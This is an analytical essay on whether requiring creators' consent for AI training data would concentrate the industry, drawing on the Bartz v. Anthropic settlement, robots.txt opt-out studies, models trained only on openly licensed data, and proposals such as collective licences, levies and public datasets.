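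Anthropic's early history complicates both sides' arguments. A co-founder downloaded Books3 in January or February 2021, when the company was just starting, according to the court ruling quoted in Willison's *Anthropic wins a major fair use victory for AI*. A newcomer with pirated books then went on to challenge OpenAI and Google, as Presser would have hoped. But it became one of the few leading companies itself, so the identity of the leaders changed more than their number. Nobody has shown how much the books contributed to its success.

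Large companies may not have needed Presser's help to get books. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss tested whether OpenAI's models recognised passages from 34 books by O'Reilly Media, the publisher that one of them founded. GPT-4o recognised paywalled text with a score of 82%, where 50% would be guessing. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI had trained on those pages. 404 Media's *Judge Rules Training AI on Authors' Books Is Legal* reports that, according to the suit against Anthropic, the company also bought used print books and scanned them. Scanning books in bulk also takes money, and it doesn't require authors' consent.

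How much Books3 improves a model is also in dispute. Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, tested language models on 12,916 books by asking them to fill in a missing name. Models did significantly better on books that were in Books3, and the difference was larger for less popular books. That makes sense, because a famous novel is quoted and summarized all over the web, while an obscure one may be available only as a whole book. Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, objects to describing this as a 21% to 23% gain in performance, since the test covers a very narrow skill. The objection is sound, because a model trained on a book will be better at filling in its characters' names but may be no better at writing or reasoning.

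Better evidence for Presser comes from researchers who tried to do without the collection. *Stacked from One* (2026), which presents a method for handling longer texts, notes that all the online copies of Books3 are gone. Its authors compared models trained with and without the books and found that those trained without them predicted text less accurately. They think this is because professional writers produce well-structured text with few errors. So the takedowns do seem to have hurt academic researchers, while a company that kept its copy lost nothing. The researchers could still train models, though, just lower-quality ones.

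### A flat fee for each work

The $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* gives an idea of what books might cost. It covers 482,460 books that Anthropic downloaded from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi, and pays about $3,000 for each before costs and fees, according to the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). By April 2026, copyright owners had filed claims for 91.3% of the books. The official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, listed the first payments as expected in the week of 23 November, at about 70% of each award.

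The payment compensates owners for past copying and gives Anthropic no permission for future use, so it isn't a licence fee. Owners also keep any claims about what Anthropic's models have produced. No author was asked beforehand, so the settlement is payment without consent. The amount reflects the risk of a trial over piracy, and a willing author might accept much less.

Anthropic could afford the settlement. The company spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*. The settlement equals about a fifth of that amount, or about two weeks of spending at the company's rate in the third quarter of 2026. It would have paid for StarCoder's main training run more than 2,300 times.

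Reaching the owners in a settlement also costs money, even before anyone is paid. The administrator's expenses are about $15 million, or $31 per book, according to the court order. For this, the administrator compiled addresses from more than 170 publishers, several authors' groups and commercial databases, wrote to nearly 595,000 people and organisations, and processed their claims. Its letters and emails reached potential owners of 99.5% of the books. This is good evidence that asking at scale is possible, at least for registered books with a known publisher.

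Suppose two developers each want 100,000 books. The smaller developer has $640,000 for training, which is what StarCoder's main run would cost at $2 per GPU-hour. The larger has $139 million, the estimated upper limit on the training cost of most Claude models released in 2026.

| Cost per book | Total | Share of the small budget | Share of the large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, a token fee | $100,000 | 16% | 0.07% |
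| $31, finding the owner and handling the paperwork | $3.1 million | 484% | 2.2% |
| $3,000, as in the settlement | $300 million | 46,875% | 216% |

Any flat price would take up a 217 times larger share of the small developer's budget than of the large developer's. The second row matters most for consent, because asking could cost nearly five times the small developer's training budget even if every author agreed to donate a book. This figure probably overstates the cost of a voluntary scheme, which wouldn't need to meet a court's standard of notice or have a process for disputes between authors and publishers. At $300 million, even the large developer would pay more for books than for the training run, but that is only 4% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in 2025.

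At roughly 130,000 tokens each, 100,000 books provide 13 billion tokens, only a little over 1% of what StarCoder trained on. Paying for pictures would be harder still, because even 10 cents for each of Stable Diffusion's training pictures would total a hundred times what O'Brien said the whole model cost.

Published deals show the same pattern. In 2024, Reuters reported that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts, and the Wall Street Journal valued OpenAI's agreement with News Corp at more than $250 million over five years. The Reddit fee alone is more than 40% of what MiniMax, one of the smaller Chinese developers, spent on research computing in a year. Such deals also don't show that the people who wrote the posts and articles consented, since the seller is the platform or the publisher.

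EFF expects little of the money to reach creators. It notes that Google reportedly paid one record company more than $400 million and that Spotify gave the major labels a combined 18% stake, but artists rarely benefited. It compares giving creators new rights to giving a bullied child "more lunch money for the bully to take". According to a Lawfare article, copyright is unlikely to weaken the power of large technology companies because the biggest copyright owners are so large themselves.

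Both points count against licensing through companies that already hold the rights, but not against asking the creator. A rule that required the creator's own agreement would make the Reddit deal harder. It would also remove some of the advantage Google and Meta get from their platforms, because old platform terms wouldn't count as consent. A rule that accepted those terms would increase that advantage, because Meta could train on its users' posts while everyone else had to pay. Step 3 of the argument is therefore much stronger against a weak consent requirement than against a strict one.

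Vincent, a computer scientist who studies bargaining over data, thinks clear rules would help everyone except a few eventual winners, even if they made training data more expensive. In his example, a large American developer risks losing $5 billion in contracts to a cheaper model that someone distilled from its own. New rules would cost the developer $2 billion in back payments to creators and $1 billion for data in the next year, but would protect the $5 billion in contracts, leaving it $2 billion ahead.

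The arithmetic gives a large company a reason to support paying creators, but the company gains by keeping a cheaper competitor out of the market, which could increase concentration. If the rules protecting a novelist's book also covered Claude's answers, small developers would have to pay for human work and would lose the option of training on those answers (distillation), one of their cheapest ways to catch up. Lawmakers could avoid that loss by protecting creators' work without restricting distillation.

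### Websites that close to crawlers

Many website owners have begun to refuse crawlers without waiting for a law. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, examined 14,000 web domains used in three common training collections. In one year, from 2023 to 2024, robots.txt files put about 5% of the text in C4, one of these collections, completely off limits. For the most important and most actively maintained sites, the figure was at least 28%. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

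These percentages describe what a developer could use if it obeyed every restriction. The text stayed in older copies of C4, so anyone who had already downloaded it kept it. Longpre and colleagues also found that a site's robots.txt and its terms often disagreed.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60% of reputable news sites refused at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023. Only 9% of misinformation sites did. A developer that respects robots.txt therefore has less and less good journalism to train on, but can still collect most of the misinformation.

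Blocking crawlers hurts some developers much more than others. Google and OpenAI can buy access, as they did from Reddit and News Corp. They also have years of older crawls, and few sites are willing to block Google's search crawler, because they would disappear from its results. A university or volunteer group usually relies on Common Crawl's public archive. When a site blocks Common Crawl to keep its pages from a large company, it also keeps them from these smaller groups. Site owners can't prevent this with robots.txt, because it lets them block a particular crawler but not allow researchers while excluding companies. Developers who ignore robots.txt lose nothing, so the restrictions most hurt small developers who obey it.

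Readers can suffer as well. In *Wait, not like that*, White, a technology writer and Wikipedia contributor, describes artists who have taken down their online galleries and sites that have added paywalls, compulsory registration and tests to prove that a visitor is human. Such tests can exclude disabled people, and paywalls exclude people who can't pay. White doesn't think site owners are wrong to be angry, since AI companies' crawlers put a heavy and expensive load on Wikipedia's servers. But she thinks these barriers damage the open web without stopping those companies.

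### Models trained on permitted data

Step 1 of the argument, that a good model needs millions of works, overlooks the possibility that enough works are available without negotiation. Several teams have tested this by training only on such works. They used different standards of permission, and none asked each creator for permission.

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how much performance models lose under the weakest standard, which is to respect opt-outs. They trained pairs of models with 1.5 billion weights, one on web text collected regardless of robots.txt restrictions and one only on text that those restrictions allowed as of January 2025. The difference in performance, which they call the data compliance gap, was close to zero for general knowledge. It was larger in specialised fields such as biomedicine, where leaving out the major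 publishers made the model worse.

A Swiss consortium applied the same standard to a much larger model, Apertus. It removed the pages of sites that had opted out by early 2025, even from crawls made years before. It trained the larger version, which has 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, that would cost about $8.8 million. On six general language tests, Apertus averaged 67.5%, compared with 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size and 69.8% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion weights. These tests are undemanding, and Apertus was weaker at mathematics and programming.

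The Common Pile sets a higher standard by including only text that is in the public domain or under licences that let anyone use, change and share it. A group led by researchers from EleutherAI and several universities released it in June 2025, almost five years after Presser's Books3 became part of the original Pile. It contains 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, public-domain books, government documents, code and transcripts of openly licensed videos. The group left out works whose licences forbid commercial use.

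They then trained two models called Comma, each with 7 billion weights, on 1 and 2 trillion tokens. The smaller run is the same size as the first Llama run, costed earlier at about $58,000, and the larger would cost about twice as much. Across eleven tests, the model trained on 1 trillion tokens averaged 54.7%, compared with 53.4% for the original Llama. The model trained on 2 trillion averaged 57.4%, compared with 55.8% for Llama 2 and 58.8% for a DeepSeek model of the same size and training length. Comma did well on knowledge and code but worse on a test of everyday common sense, perhaps because openly licensed text contains few personal blogs and stories.

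For images, Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (2023) trained CommonCanvas on about 70 million pictures under Creative Commons licences. Most of the pictures had no useful description, so the team used another model, BLIP-2, to write captions. They needed as little as 3% as many pictures as Stable Diffusion 2 used, and people who compared the results judged their largest model about as good. The permission isn't quite complete, because BLIP-2 had learned partly from LAION's scraped pictures.

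| Model | What counted as permission | Training data | Model it roughly matched | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonCanvas | Creative Commons licence | 70 million pictures | Stable Diffusion 2 | 11 months |
| Comma, first version | Open licence or public domain | 1 trillion tokens | Llama, 7 billion weights | 28 months |
| Comma, second version | Open licence or public domain | 2 trillion tokens | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 23 months |
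| Apertus | No opt-out | 15 trillion tokens | Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 14 months |

The delays understate how far these models are from the frontier, because some of the models in the fourth column weren't leaders when they came out. The gap with today's models is larger. If CommonCanvas is about as good as Stable Diffusion 2.1, people voting blind would prefer the best proprietary model of September 2026 to it about 98% of the time. Apertus used about a sixteenth of the computing that Anthropic gives as the upper limit for most of this year's Claude models, and the second Comma model used less than a thousandth.

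Most of that gap comes from spending on computing, not from permission. Models trained with the same amount of computing on permitted and unpermitted text performed similarly. BigCode's small code models are a partial exception, because they did better when trained on code regardless of its licence.

Permitted data runs short at larger scale. To reach 2 trillion tokens, Comma's developers had to repeat some sources many times, and a model learns less from a text each time it is repeated. Alibaba trained its small Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, and they are far better than Comma at a similar size. So a small developer can train a respectable model on openly licensed work without paying for any of it, but one who wants to compete with the leaders would soon run out and have to buy licences or generate synthetic text. Large companies can afford to do much more of both. Requiring an open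 licence or a paid one would therefore widen the large companies' lead at the frontier, while making little difference to the small models that most independent developers train.

### Learning a style from a few pictures

In *Opt-In Art* (2025), Ren, Materzynska and colleagues tested how much art an image model must be trained on before it can make art. They filtered paintings, drawings and other graphic art out of a large set of photographs, though the imperfect filter may have left a little in, and trained a model on the rest. By itself, the model could barely imitate an artistic style. The researchers then gave it a small add-on trained on a few examples of one artist's work, and people judged its imitations about as good as those of models trained on millions of artworks. The model had learned much of what it needed, such as shapes, colours and composition, from ordinary photographs.

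This finding helps developers who want to avoid unlicensed art, because the base model can do without it. It is less reassuring for artists. Removing every illustration from pretraining would not have protected Hollie Mengert, whose imitator needed only 32 of her pictures and a downloadable model.

Someone who fine-tunes a model on Mengert's work has one artist to ask, plus a few clients who own some of the pictures, and can do it by email. The argument that requiring consent favours large companies does not apply here, since a student can ask as easily as Google can. If lawmakers required opt-in consent only for training on a particular person's work in order to imitate them, they would address one of artists' main complaints and hardly affect who can train a model.

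### Policies that try to serve both aims

A policy could protect small developers by making permission cheaper to get or by tying its price to what the developer can pay. The main proposals use these approaches but differ in how much say they give the creator.

Under a **collective licence**, a society negotiates for many creators at once and shares out the money. Stim, which represents Swedish songwriters, introduced one for AI training in September 2025, with payments that depend partly on the developer's revenue. A developer signs one contract instead of thousands, which removes most of the $31 per work. If the society licenses only the work of members who opted in, those creators have consented. But some countries also allow extended collective licences, which cover people who never joined unless they object, so they work like an opt-out.

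White and Vincent both favour collective bargaining. White points out that unions have long negotiated terms of use and pay, and that an agreement with AI companies could also cover credit and support for open projects. She suggests Wikimedia Enterprise as a model. It charges companies for fast, high-volume access to Wikipedia's content, while anyone else can read and download it for free. The largest users pay the most, whereas a flat fee would charge every user the same amount.

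A **levy** is a charge set by law, usually as a share of revenue, with the proceeds going to creators. Of the policies, it burdens small developers least. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.286 billion, so a 1% levy would have raised about $163 million. A volunteer group that gave its model away would have paid nothing. But a levy gives creators no right to refuse, and one based on revenue does not capture what clients save by replacing an illustrator with a free model.

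In *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, Frank Pasquale, Thomas Malone and Andrew Ting propose a **learnright**, an exclusive right to license work for AI training, which they prefer to a levy. They argue that it should apply to machines, not people, because AI systems process information far faster and more cheaply, and that current copyright policy favours mechanical processing of texts over human reading. Because the owner could refuse, this is the strongest of the proposals on consent, at least where the owner is also the creator.

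They expect the market to keep prices reasonable, because a developer who finds one source too expensive can use many others. That is plausible for general knowledge, and Comma's results support it. It is less plausible for biomedical research, where Fan and colleagues found that a few publishers made a difference. Competition among sellers also doesn't reduce the cost of making thousands of separate agreements, so small developers would probably still need a collective licence or an exemption.

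The last option is a **publicly funded dataset**, for which a government or foundation pays once to gather the permissions and lets others use the result. Harvard's library released a collection of this kind in June 2025, partly funded by Microsoft and OpenAI, with almost a million public-domain books containing 242 billion tokens. That is about five times as many books as Books3, and the rights cost nothing, but most of the books are old, so a model can't learn much about the present from them. A public body could add newer books by paying authors who opt in. At $3,000 each, 100,000 books would cost $300 million, but many authors might accept less from a public project.

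| Policy | Can the creator refuse? | Burden on a small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate private licences | Yes, if the creator holds the rights | Very heavy |
| Collective licence | Yes, if members opt in | Moderate, or light if fees depend on revenue |
| Levy on revenue | No | Light |
| Learnright | Yes, if the creator holds the rights | Heavy without a collective licence |
| Public opt-in dataset | Yes | None for the data |

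A public dataset gives creators a real choice and is free for small developers, but Vincent warns that open data may help non-profits and public projects less than private companies with more computing power. To reduce concentration, a government could charge the largest companies for access or give smaller developers computing time along with the data.
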